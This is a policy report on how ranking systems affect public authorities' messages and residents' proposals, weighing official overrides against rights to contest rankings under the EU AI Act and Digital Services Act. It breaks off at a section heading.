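# Overruling and contesting automated content ranking used by public authorities

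## How public authorities use ranking systems, and who controls them

A ranking system is software that sets the order in which people see items, such as posts in a social media feed, residents' proposals on a city website or messages in an official's queue. Public authorities are government bodies that publish through such software, run it or rely on it. Emergency agencies post warnings on feeds that private companies arrange. City halls run websites where residents' proposals compete for support. Staff who receive more messages than they can read start at the top of a sorted list. A badly placed item can fail even though nobody rejected it. Often neither the responsible official nor the affected person (anyone whose content, proposal or access to information depends on the order) can move it. People disagree about who should have that power and whether government should have any part in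 it.

### How a feed gets its order

Most large social media feeds follow the same recipe. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because the company has published much of its code. When someone opens the app, the system first gathers candidates: about 1,500 posts per request in the 2023 version, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, roughly half of them from accounts the viewer follows. A model then estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like each post, reply to it, repost it or react against it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

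$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of response $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform operator (the company or body that sets and runs the ranking system) gives to that response.

Suppose a county announces that a bridge has closed, and another account claims that the closure is a pretext. The model gives a certain viewer a 30% chance of liking the county's notice and a 1% chance of replying to it; for the rival claim the chances are 5% and 3%. X's 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. The notice therefore scores 0.285, the claim scores 0.43, and the claim comes first. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply down to 5.0. The like stayed at 0.5, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author traced the new code with the help of AI. Now the notice scores 0.20 and the claim 0.175, and the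 order flips, though nobody has touched either post. (The probabilities are invented, and a real score includes many more responses.)

Predicting a reply is a forecasting task, as Li and Gao point out, but the platform judges how much a reply is worth. *Suggested for You*, Bundtzen's 2022 paper for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, lists Facebook's older values as one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. Engineers may tune such numbers, but she adds that company leadership chooses the top-line metrics, such as daily users or time spent, by which everyone judges the ranking.

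The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, but people often misread them as points added or subtracted for actions already taken. X's code gives a predicted report a weight of about minus 234, which led to a popular but false claim that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR explains that the formula uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, not a count of reports. Mass reporting of a city's post therefore does not subtract a fixed amount from its score, although the reports could still affect the post through moderation or the model's later training.

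The system adjusts each post's score after calculating the sum. On JOPR's reading of the 2026 code, an author's second post in a viewer's feed keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. If an agency publishes eight updates during a flood, only one can therefore keep its full score in a follower's feed, and all eight lose points with residents who don't follow the agency. The system also filters out posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes in advertisements.

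Simple rules, such as sorting by date or by votes, also rank content. Many early platforms showed the newest post first (Withrow and Weissmann, 2025, *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*), which favours whoever posted last. Sorting by votes favours items that already have votes, and people can only vote for what they have seen. Both rules affect an item's exposure, which is the chance of being seen that its positions give it over time. They are easier to explain than a prediction model, which is one reason to keep one of them, or a random order, as a fallback ordering for when the normal ranking is switched off.

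### Three public uses

The most familiar use is posting on a commercial feed. *Engage and Mobilize!* (Purohit, Buntain and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 150 emergency management professionals in the United States and Europe in 2022 and interviewed 11. It concludes that social media has become an ordinary part of agencies' work. Staff at local agencies value it especially highly for informing the public and learning what is happening on the ground. Recruiting through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn probably drew in keen users, so the survey is better evidence of what agencies do with these feeds than of how many agencies do it. When a county posts an evacuation notice, it controls the wording and timing, but the operator's ranking system determines where the notice appears in each resident's feed.

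A city can also run a participation platform, a website where residents submit, discuss and support proposals. Consul is one open-source program for this, and participatory budgets such as Munich's, in which residents propose projects for public money, are a typical use. If the page lists the most supported proposals first, a playground that gathers 200 supporters in its first week appears at the top for later visitors, while a bus shelter proposed in the last week starts at the bottom. This order comes from the default sort someone chose, not from the city's rating of the proposals.

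In the third use, officials are the readers. Purohit and colleagues find hundreds of papers on systems that filter, prioritise or summarise social media messages before emergency staff see them, largely to spare those staff from overload. Some of the systems pick out requests that a responder could act on. In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, which the same researchers cite, 80% of the general population expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media regularly. This use is thus documented in emergency management, though a paper that describes a tool does not establish that a particular agency relies on it. If a duty officer opens a queue of 2,000 posts sorted by estimated urgency and has time to read 150, the software's ranking in effect determines whose posts the agency reads. A team that reads consultation responses in an order set by software would be in the same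 position, with more time and usually less at stake.

Control lies in different hands in each case.

| Use | Who sets the rule | Who can see its effects | Who can change a result | Who answers to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency posts on a commercial feed | The platform operator | The operator in full; the agency for its own view counts; researchers in part | The operator; the agency can only post again or pay for reach | The agency for its message; the operator answers to regulators where a law reaches it |
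| City runs a participation platform | The city, often by accepting the software's default | City staff with access to usage data; residents see the order but not its effect on support | City administrators, if the software gives them a control | The city |
| Staff read messages in a software-made order | The supplier, or the team that configures the tool | Staff, for the items they open; senders see nothing | Staff, by re-sorting or reading further down | The authority whose staff read the messages |

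A publicly accountable body controls the ranking rule in each of these systems except the commercial feed. A city that dislikes its default sort can change it, and its council can ask why it has not. The reading queue is harder for residents to question because they cannot see how it ranks their messages. A resident can see that a post attracted few views, but not that a message sat at place 900 in an agency's queue.

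Outsiders could once see little of how X's commercial feed works, and can now see more. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where it relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not published. The parts that decide what to filter and how to rank were among the hardest to inspect. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that in August 2026 X published a codebase 10 to 15 times larger, this time including the parameters that weigh different signals. X still withholds the systems that use Grok, its language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, as Bekavac and Mayer point out. Even a county official who understood all the code could not tell from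 it why a particular notice reached so few people, because reach also depends on each viewer's history.

### Removal, demotion and a low rank

That official might suspect that the operator removed the notice, that it demoted the notice (left it up but deliberately reduced its visibility), or that the notice simply scored low under the rule that applies to every post. The author's legal rights depend on which of these happened. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, an operator that removes or demotes a post as illegal or contrary to its terms must give the author its reasons. An ordinary low score does not trigger this duty. Bekavac and Mayer list the Act's general obligations, which still apply: platforms must disclose the main parameters of their ranking in plain language, and the largest must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling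 the viewer.

X's 2026 code scores posts in one system and decides whether they may appear in another. According to JOPR, the second system can allow a post, cover it with a warning screen, or drop it, and it applies 26 more checks when the viewer does not follow the author. The same post can therefore be hidden from non-followers but visible to followers. For a transport authority whose passengers mostly do not follow it, this is close to removing the post, though it stays online. JOPR also describes a filter that X wrote for Brazil's electoral law in 2026, which takes qualifying posts out of recommendations but treats posts from followed accounts differently. In this case, a legislature has already changed what a commercial feed recommends without ordering anyone to delete posts.

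The line between demotion and low rank is not always sharp. An engineer may deliberately discount every author's third post, but that singles nobody out, so it makes more sense to treat it as ordinary scoring. A spam label on one agency's account is a demotion even if software applied it automatically. Authors usually see only low view counts in either case, which is why there has been a long argument over "shadow banning". ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) defines the term as cutting the audience for a user's posts without telling them, which X has always denied doing. With the August release, X began a pilot that lets some users look up labels that may limit their visibility. Kumari reports that the company selects participants at random from accounts at least a year old that posted ten times or more in the previous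 month. An agency that posts only in emergencies might not qualify.

### Oversight, override and contestability

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice, understand and change what an automated system does. A press officer has only the first part of that ability if they can see that a flood warning reached few people but cannot find out why or change its ranking.

Discussions of oversight commonly place the person in one of three positions, although usage varies. With a human in the loop, no result takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. A human over the loop sets the rules and limits and decides whether to run the system at all, but does not follow individual results. Speed and volume largely determine which position is practical. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance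 for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on keeping prediction, recommendation, decision and execution separate. A person can step in wherever there is time between these stages. A commercial feed leaves almost no time because the app predicts, sorts and displays while it loads, so nobody can approve each order in advance. A consultation team with a list of 40 summaries can easily have a manager check the order before colleagues start reading. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

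An override is a control that lets an authorised person replace, reverse or suspend the system's result. A city administrator replaces a result by pinning a notice to the top of a page, reverses one by lifting a mistaken spam label, and suspends the ranking by switching the whole page to newest first. Contestability is the ability of an affected person outside the organisation to challenge a result before someone who can change it and must answer. Either can exist without the other. A city may give its staff an override but give residents no way to ask for its use, or it may publish a complaints form that goes to a clerk with no access to the ranking. ETV Bharat reports that, under X's August release, developers can propose changes to the code and X's engineers can review the proposals. This falls short of contestability because it gives nobody a right to an answer about a particular post.

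### Four views and the facts that divide them

One view is that officials should be able to override the ranking, because they answer for public messages and can act while a warning is still useful. A second is that affected people should be able to challenge the ranking, because they know how it harmed them and officials may have their own reasons for leaving an item where it is. A third is that the ranking rule should be under public control, because correcting results one at a time leaves the weights that produced them unchanged. A fourth is that government should not intervene in the ranking. Withrow and Weissmann, writing for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, warn that too much regulation "invites government control over the free flow of information".

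This dispute is partly about values, but much of it depends on three questions of fact: how much ranking changes what reaches the public, whether officials who can override a ranking correct the right errors, and whether appeals and user controls change rankings.

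## The case for giving officials the power to overrule the ranking

The case for an override starts from the fact that officials can be held responsible for things they have no power to change. Warning the public about floods is part of a county press officer's job, but if a commercial feed ranks her warning low, she cannot move it up. If the flood then catches people unprepared, the county will have to explain why they didn't know.

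The argument for an override is that a commercial feed ranks posts by predicted reactions, and people may react very little to a post they badly need. Some important posts will therefore rank too low even when the software works as intended. Residents can complain that a flood warning ranked too low, but their complaints come too late if the flood arrives first. The operator's staff could step in, but they don't know which roads flood and they don't answer to the county's voters. A county official knows the roads and answers to those voters, so she should have a control that changes the ranking. The argument is simpler for a participation platform or a reading queue, because the authority runs the system or chose it. Staff who can see an error on the city's own page should be able to fix it.

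### What it takes to correct a ranking

To correct a ranking error, someone has to notice it, understand it, have the authority to act, have a control that changes the result, and do all of this in time. Each condition can fail on its own. A press officer who sees only a total view count may not notice that the warning missed the two streets nearest the river. If she notices but mistakes a low score for a technical fault, she will report a bug and wait. A junior officer may need a director's approval at midnight. Even if the other four conditions are met, an official without the control can describe the failure accurately but cannot prevent it.

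Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the same distinction through older research on aircraft and remote-controlled machines. A friend who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and normally expects nothing back. In a robot's control loop, a person receives readings from the machine and sends instructions back. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase "human in the loop" blurs these two meanings, which makes a system sound safe even when the person in it can only watch. The press officer is in the loop only in the sense of being kept informed.

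Timing is easy to overlook, because a control that works in a test can still come too late in use. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, give trainees a fictional case in which a driverless taxi enters a lane of oncoming traffic. Remote support takes two minutes to respond, and the operator then needs ten seconds to put the car right. The tolerable delay depends on the use. A flood warning that reaches the top of the feed after three hours may be useless. If voting on proposals stays open for weeks, a city can correct their order the next morning without much harm.

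The list of five conditions could easily be wrong, so it is worth testing against a more careful one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed human oversight. It defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening in it to reduce risk. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening succeeds if the overseer is capable of acting, which includes having permission and skill, and if an intervention is feasible, meaning that it exists, fits the situation and addresses the risk.

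All five conditions fit this scheme. Noticing covers both availability and detection, and separating them helps with ranking. The press officer can see her own view count, but she can't see where the warning stood in residents' feeds or what stood above it, which is the information that would reveal an error, so training her to look harder would not help. Understanding corresponds to interpretation, authority to part of capability, and the control to feasibility. Time matters at both ends of the scheme, because late information delays the overseer and a slow intervention delays the result.

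The framework also includes things that the list leaves out, such as willingness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate set of requirements, by Sterz and colleagues, that also includes willingness. Under these requirements, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted or drunk, for instance), and the intention to do the job properly. An official could meet all five conditions on the list and still leave an error alone because she fears a row about favouring government posts. She could also use the control to promote the mayor. The conditions make correction possible but do not ensure that officials make the right corrections. Experiments on human overseers are needed to test whether they do.

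Motivation depends partly on how the work is arranged. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, specialists had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers graded by an AI system, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. An official checking a ranking for misplaced items would probably have a similar experience, especially with a queue of 2,000 posts.

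The second addition is feedback, so that the press officer can see whether her override worked. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a repeating process in which the overseer acts, looks at what changed, and decides whether to act again. If the operator pins the warning but the press officer's view count updates only the next day, she cannot tell in time whether to send out a loudspeaker van.

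This framework comes from expert discussion and does not show that meeting its preconditions reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues tried it by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They found a weakness in the hiring case, where two designated overseers might each have left a problem to the other. None of the four cases is a content feed, and feeds differ from most of them in ways that make the missing control more serious.

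### Why a ranking is harder to overrule than a single decision

One of the framework's examples is a radiologist who reads a scan, sees that the software has missed a bleed, and changes the report. The correction applies to one patient's report, and it lasts. A ranking system has no single, lasting output to correct. To take a plausible hypothetical, if 200,000 county residents each open an app five times a day, the system produces a million rankings a day for that county alone. The rankings differ by viewer, and the app has already replaced a bad one by the time an official hears about it.

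So she has no decision to reverse. She would have to give an instruction about rankings that do not exist yet, such as "show this warning near the top for everyone in these districts until six tomorrow morning". This is a small rule rather than a correction, and it raises questions the radiologist never faces about which districts to include, how near the top to put the warning, and who will remember to end it.

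Errors are also hard to detect from a single feed. A resident who doesn't see the warning may have seen ten posts about the flood already, or may live on a hill. The problem shows up only in totals, for example when 4% of people near the river have seen the warning and 30% of people elsewhere have. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone stops or changes individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies totals over days or weeks and then redesigns or retrains the system. Responding to a flood requires studying totals and acting on them in real time. The operator currently has the data and speed to do this, but the agency lacks both.

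Finally, raising one item lowers others. If the warning moves from place 30 to place 1, the 29 posts above it each drop by one place, and no single author loses much. But if the police, the water company, the school board and the health service all pin something on the same evening, a resident may scroll through a full screen of official notices before reaching a neighbour's offer of sandbags. Unlike a radiologist's correction to one report, which makes no other patient's report worse, an override on a feed always disadvantages people who never learn of it. This is one reason to consider the rights of affected people alongside the powers of officials.

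### A flood warning against a local video

An invented example shows how little an agency can do by itself. Suppose a feed uses three predictions and gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and continued watching 2. For a typical resident, the model makes these predictions about the county's warning, about a popular local video, and about a version of the warning that the county has recast as a video:

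| Post | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 10) | Continued watching (weight 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood warning, original | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Local video | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| Flood warning, recast as a video | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The original warning scores 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.16, and the local video scores more than nine times as high. Most people who read a flood warning have no reason to like it or to linger. They read it and go to move the car, as the county wants, but this adds almost nothing to the warning's score.

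The agency can recast its warning as a video to suit the formula. This more than quadruples its score, to 0.73, but that is still only half the local video's, so the warning ranks lower. Filming also takes time during a flood, and a resident who needs one road name has to sit through the rest of the video.

What it cannot change is the weights. It is tempting to conclude that with better weights the warning would win, but in this example that is false. The warning has a lower prediction than the local video in all three columns, and so does the recast version. Whatever positive weights the operator chooses, the local video comes first:

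$$w_1(0.08) + w_2(0.02) + w_3(0.60) \;>\; w_1(0.01) + w_2(0.005) + w_3(0.05)$$

To get the original warning to the top, someone has to bring in a consideration that the three predictions leave out. The operator could add a bonus for official warnings, which would have to exceed 1.32 here, or a person could place the warning by hand. (A real feed has more signals, some with negative weights. If many viewers were likely to report the local video, it could fall below the warning without anyone's help.)

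The arithmetic supports an override most strongly here, because a post can be both urgent and unengaging, and no rebalancing of likes, comments and watching time will pick it out. The example doesn't show how often this happens or how many residents would miss the warning, since many will hear of the flood in other ways.

### What an override could consist of

"Override" can refer to several possible controls that do different things. Some would not have helped with the flood warning.

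| Control | Effect in the flood example | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Pin an item | Puts the warning first whatever its score, until the pin expires | The operator, at the request of an agency it has verified; on a city's own page, the duty officer |
| Exempt an item from demotion | Restores the score to 0.16 if a spam label had cut it; does not lift it above the local video | The operator, for verified agencies; a city's moderators on its own platform |
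| Reorder items by hand | Could place the warning second or fifth instead of first | City administrators or the staff who read a queue; impractical on a feed that differs by viewer |
| Suspend the ranking in favour of a fallback ordering | Newest first puts the warning high for a while, then lets it sink | The operator for a whole area; residents for their own feeds; a city for its own page |
| Log the reason | Moves nothing; records who acted, why and for how long | Whoever uses one of the other controls, with someone else reading the log |

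Pinning works better than boosting. If the operator multiplied the warning's score by ten, it would reach 1.6 and rank above the local video, but the next video might score 1.9. A pin keeps the warning at the top whatever else people post that evening. It has to end, though, and an official busy with a flood may forget to remove it. A default expiry of, say, six hours would prevent most of these lapses.

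An exemption from demotion is a smaller request, and an operator would probably grant it more readily. It protects an agency from mistakes such as a spam filter demoting eight similar updates posted in an hour. It gives the agency no advantage over anyone else's ordinary post, so the local video in the example would stay in first place.

Suspending the ranking is the bluntest control. If posts appear newest first, a warning goes to the top as soon as the county posts it, but later posts, including rumours, push it down. On a busy night it could be 50 places down within the hour, and the county would have to keep reposting it. European users of the largest platforms already have a form of this control, because they can choose a feed that doesn't use profiling. Suspension suits participation platforms better, because nobody's safety depends on which proposal comes first. If a city finds that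 early proposals are collecting all the support, it can switch the page to a random order for the rest of the voting period.

Who should hold each control depends mostly on who runs the system. A public broadcaster with its own streaming app could give its editors all five, because it also operates the platform. A city is in the same position on its own website. On a commercial feed, unless the operator builds the agency its own control, the agency can at most have a right to make requests and a promise of a quick answer. The company still decides whether to act, so whether this arrangement counts as an override depends on how often the company refuses and how long it takes.

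Gaube and colleagues point out that one person can be both the user of a system and its overseer, as the press officer would be if she wrote the warning and also decided to pin it. This is efficient during a flood, but it is a conflict of interest when the post is about the county's new budget, and a second person should then have to approve the pin. When two people have the same power, each may leave the job to the other, as the template exercise on hiring suggested, so the rules need to name one of them for each shift.

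The log may do the most to make the other controls acceptable, although it looks like the least important. Prégent and Grinbaum's catalogue of measures for putting ethical requirements into practice includes automated decisions that people can pause, override or reverse, set thresholds at which a system hands a case to a human, and logs from which an outsider could reconstruct a decision. They also suggest that organisations look for patterns in their own restrictions to detect systematic censorship or bias. For overrides, a reviewer would look at a year's pins together. One pinned post about a road scheme proves little, but 40 pinned posts in the month before a vote would need an explanation. Prégent and Grinbaum add that detailed logs can themselves create privacy risks. Their catalogue is a training aid for AI systems in general, and their pilot sessions tested whether people could use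 it, not whether the measures work.

An override can also become a target for attackers, as Gaube and colleagues note of oversight arrangements in general. A stolen password is more dangerous if it lets someone pin a false evacuation order to the top of every local feed than if it only lets them post one. This is a reason to let only a few people pin posts and to require a second form of identification, though each added check takes time.

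The table does not include the power to lower a named person's post, and the case for an override does not require it. The press officer complains that residents can't see her warning, and raising the warning solves that problem. If she could also lower a post that called the warning exaggerated, she would have a power over her critics that the argument does not support. Reordering posts on a city's own page can have the same effect, so the city should log it as carefully as a removal.

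### What the AI Act requires

European law sets out most of the five conditions, though mainly for other kinds of system. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or similar means. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

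Article 14 is mostly about what the provider builds. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Together, they cover noticing, understanding, authority and control, but neither sets a response time. One can argue that oversight that always comes too late is not "effective", but a court or regulator would have to accept that argument.

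These duties do not apply to most content ranking, because they cover software only if it is an AI system and the Act classes it as high-risk.

Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* reproduces the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A model that predicts each viewer's response easily meets this definition. A sort by date or number of votes probably doesn't, because a person has written the whole rule and the software only applies it. A city that lists proposals by support would then have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, even if the order strongly affects which playground gets funded.

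Under the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a prediction model is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended use, unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The entry closest to a feed covers systems intended to be used to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, as quoted in European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), a comment on the Commission's draft guidance. This excludes an ordinary feed, which may well affect votes but is intended to hold attention. The European Commission's *Recital 62* also exempts tools whose output voters are not directly exposed to, such as software for organising a campaign. A participatory budget is harder to classify because residents vote in it, but it is not clear that the vote is a referendum, and a default sort is rarely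 an attempt to influence it.

A reading queue might fall under Annex III, which also lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching first responders. A tool that sorts public posts so that a duty officer can follow events is not obviously covered, but one that decides which pleas for rescue the dispatchers see first might be. If it is, the agency would have to give its staff the authority and support that Article 26 describes.

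The European Parliament's 2023 version of the Act also listed as high-risk the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to select user-generated content, according to the legal publisher Chambers and Partners. The news site EUbusiness gives the threshold as 45 million users. The Act adopted in 2024 left these systems out, so Article 14 does not require their operators to build a control that reverses a ranking, though large feeds remain subject to the Digital Services Act.

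Even if Parliament had succeeded, the control would have gone to the feed's operator, not the county. VDE, a German engineering association, quotes a definition of a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". An agency that only posts on a feed does not run the ranking under its own authority. The operator would have had to appoint the overseers, and would have chosen its own employees.

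The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, has also postponed the duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems in the Annex III fields must now comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. High-risk AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028. An authority that wants an override before then will have to write it into a contract or a policy of its own, and for most rankings this will remain true afterwards.

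### Blame without control

Officials have a personal stake in this too. In 2019, the researcher M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in automated systems. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person with little control over events can take the blame and protect the organisation that designed the machine. Citing her work, Gaube and colleagues say that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

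After the flood, an inquiry will ask why residents near the river had no warning, and the press officer is likely to be blamed. The operator can truthfully reply that its system treated the post like any other. The county posted the warning on time, but "the algorithm ranked it low" sounds like an excuse, and her name is on the communications plan. If she has to answer for the result, it seems fair that she should have had some power over it.

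But this argument supports only an override that works. If the operator gives her a pin button but no information about where her posts appear, she won't know that the warning has sunk, so she won't press the button. The inquiry will then find that she had a control and didn't use it, which leaves her less protected than if she'd had no button and could say there was nothing she could have done. Wilson and colleagues quote a related warning from Ben Green that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. A nominal overseer can even weaken the position of affected people, because some of the rights in European data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

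A county can reduce this risk by writing down what the press officer can see, what she can change and how quickly she has to act, and by holding her responsible only for those things. The log also helps her, because if it shows that she requested a pin at 18:05 and the operator placed it at 21:40, the inquiry will know to examine the operator's delay.

### Is it enough to choose the software, or to leave?

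A sceptic might reply that public authorities already have plenty of oversight, because they decide which software to buy and can stop using a platform if they dislike how it ranks their posts.

When an authority buys ranking software, it can prevent many problems through procurement. A city can refuse any participation platform on which its staff cannot pin an item, change the order or switch to newest first. If it uses an open-source program such as Consul, it can change the code itself. But these features are themselves a way to overrule the ranking, so procurement does not remove the need for that power. A city that forgot to ask for them may have to wait years for the next contract, even if its residents vote on proposals next month. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, choosing a supplier is a systemic intervention, which can prevent future harm but does not change the order on the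 page today.

An agency that uses a commercial feed usually has no tender in which to ask for the power to overrule the ranking. It accepts standard terms, and can buy advertising but not a different formula. If it leaves, its flood warning, already ranked low, disappears from the feed while the rumours about the flood remain. The agency would also no longer see what residents are reporting there. Threatening to leave might work if every agency in a country did it together, since a feed without official news would be less useful, but the company would hardly notice one county's departure.

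The sceptic is right that alternatives weaken the case for overruling the ranking. If a county can send an alert straight to every phone near the river, a low rank on a feed does far less damage. But residents who get too many alarms turn them off, so the authority will sound one for an evacuation but not for a change to the sandbag collection point, a closed school or the last day of a consultation. For notices like these, which matter to many people but don't justify an alarm, the authority depends most on a ranking it cannot correct.

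## The case for letting affected people challenge the ranking

An override corrects only the errors that an official notices and cares about. The press officer cares about her flood warning, so she will probably check whether it is reaching people. Nobody at the county has the same reason to check a resident's post, or to ask why one proposal on the city's website has attracted so little support. Supporters of a right to challenge the ranking want the people it harms to be able to raise such errors themselves.

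Suppose a resident who uses a wheelchair asks, through her city's participatory budget, for a ramp at the side entrance of a library. The library stands on a district boundary, and the software files her proposal under the wrong district. Neighbours who browse their own district never see it, so it gets few supporters and looks unpopular to an official reading the list. The resident knows where the library is and spots the mistake at once, but she can't correct it.

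Supporters also think the city owes an explanation to anyone whose proposal falls short, because it exercises public power when it uses the ranking to choose which proposals to fund. Letting an official override the ranking creates no such duty. The official may correct a proposal's position as a favour, but may also be too busy to review it.

Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) makes the legal case for adding an individual right to contest decisions to American proposals for regulating AI, which mostly try to govern whole systems in advance. It models this right on due process, the principle that the state must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. *Challenging the Machine*, a Lawfare article on AI in government, points out that individual challenges can also help other people, because a challenge to one decision may uncover a systemic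 error. If the software misfiled the ramp, it has probably misfiled other proposals near the boundary.

### From a right to a procedure

A right to challenge can mean very little in practice. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) summarises two distinctions that Kaminski and Urban draw between contestation schemes. The first is between a contestation rule, which fixes details in advance, such as how people learn of a decision and how long they have to complain, and a contestation standard, which establishes only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to later decision makers. The second is between procedural schemes, which give people a way to complain, and substantive ones, which also set out grounds on which a complaint can succeed.

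If a city announces only that "residents may challenge the order of proposals", it sets no deadline and no grounds for a challenge. It could keep that promise by sending a resident a polite reply after voting closes. If it also commits to answer within three working days and to correct any proposal filed under the wrong district, she has a deadline and a ground on which she can win. The deadline is especially important in a ranking because other proposals gather support while she waits. A detailed rule may leave out an error nobody foresaw, so the city would probably want a general ground as well.

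Who bears the burden of proof also affects whether the resident can win. Hirsbrunner and colleagues argue that the operator should have to show that the decision was fair. The resident can see her proposal's place and perhaps its category, but not how many people opened the page for her district.

The legal scholar Marco Almada argues that software must be designed from the start to let people challenge its decisions. At a minimum, he writes, people must be able to "effectively seek human intervention in a given automated decision" (quoted in *Designing for Contestation*, 2021). In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), he identifies two weaknesses in existing rights to human intervention. It is unclear whether they cover only decisions with no human involvement or also those that software effectively shapes. Even where a right clearly applies, people may lack the information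 to use it, or the human who intervenes may introduce their own biases. He concludes that contestability must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

In the library case, this would start with keeping records. If the software stores only the current order, nobody can find out three weeks later which district page showed the ramp and for how long. Almada also wants a representative sample of affected people to take part in the design. Residents who tested the site before launch might have noticed that a building can serve two districts.

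Human intervention does not by itself answer a challenge. In *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, Sarra (2020) argues that the European right to contest an automated decision is more than the right to human intervention. If a clerk opens the list, sees that the ramp has few supporters and confirms its place, he has intervened without considering her argument about the district.

### What Australian organisations asked for

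In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including one that people affected by an algorithm must have an efficient process for challenging its use or output. The consultation drew more than 130 written submissions, and respondents agreed to the publication of 116. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) searched these 116 for words such as "appeal", "redress" and "compensation", and analysed the relevant passages in the 65 that used at least one. Lyons coded the passages and grouped them into themes. Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, so the study is better evidence of the views of organisations that might run an appeals process than of the views of people who would need one.

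The submissions differed on whether contestability is valuable in itself or as a means to fairness and accountability, but they generally treated it as protection for individuals against more powerful decision makers. Most described an appeal after the event, in which a person learns of the decision and of the right to contest it, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new outcome. None described in detail how someone would ask for the review. For the review itself, they mostly relied on complaints offices, ombudsmen, tribunals and courts, which already review human decisions, and several said the reviewer must be human.

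Lyons and colleagues criticise this reliance on familiar institutions. They argue that existing procedures developed to catch human error and bias, and that few submissions addressed whether those procedures would suit software. It is not obvious what a human reviewer of an algorithm's decision should examine. She could check the input data, study how the algorithm works, or make an entirely new decision, in which case someone must specify which rules she should follow. Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with requests.

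The criticism applies especially well to rankings. On a page sorted by support, a reviewer cannot sensibly decide afresh that the ramp belongs in eleventh place, because the sort never assessed its merit. She can check that the library is in the other district and correct the record, and the software can then re-sort the page in a second. Lyons and colleagues mention Almada's suggestion of a similar division of labour, in which a trusted third party's algorithm could review some decisions automatically. A person would still have to settle disputed facts.

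They also use Australia's "robo-debt" scandal to show how little individual appeals may achieve. For four years, an automated system compared welfare payments with tax returns and sent people debt notices that pressed them to prove they owed nothing. Many recipients never contested the notices. A tribunal overturned debts for some who appealed, on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action.

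Robo-debt victims received a letter, but someone whose post ranks low may never suspect anything. A single author can rarely show a pattern, though 500 people who post in a minority language may find one by comparing their view counts. A number of the Australian submissions called for class actions, and some called for letting other people contest on an affected person's behalf. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law article, also calls for recognising several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. For rankings, such a right would often be the only practical way to gather the evidence.

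### Which administrative duties fit a position in a list

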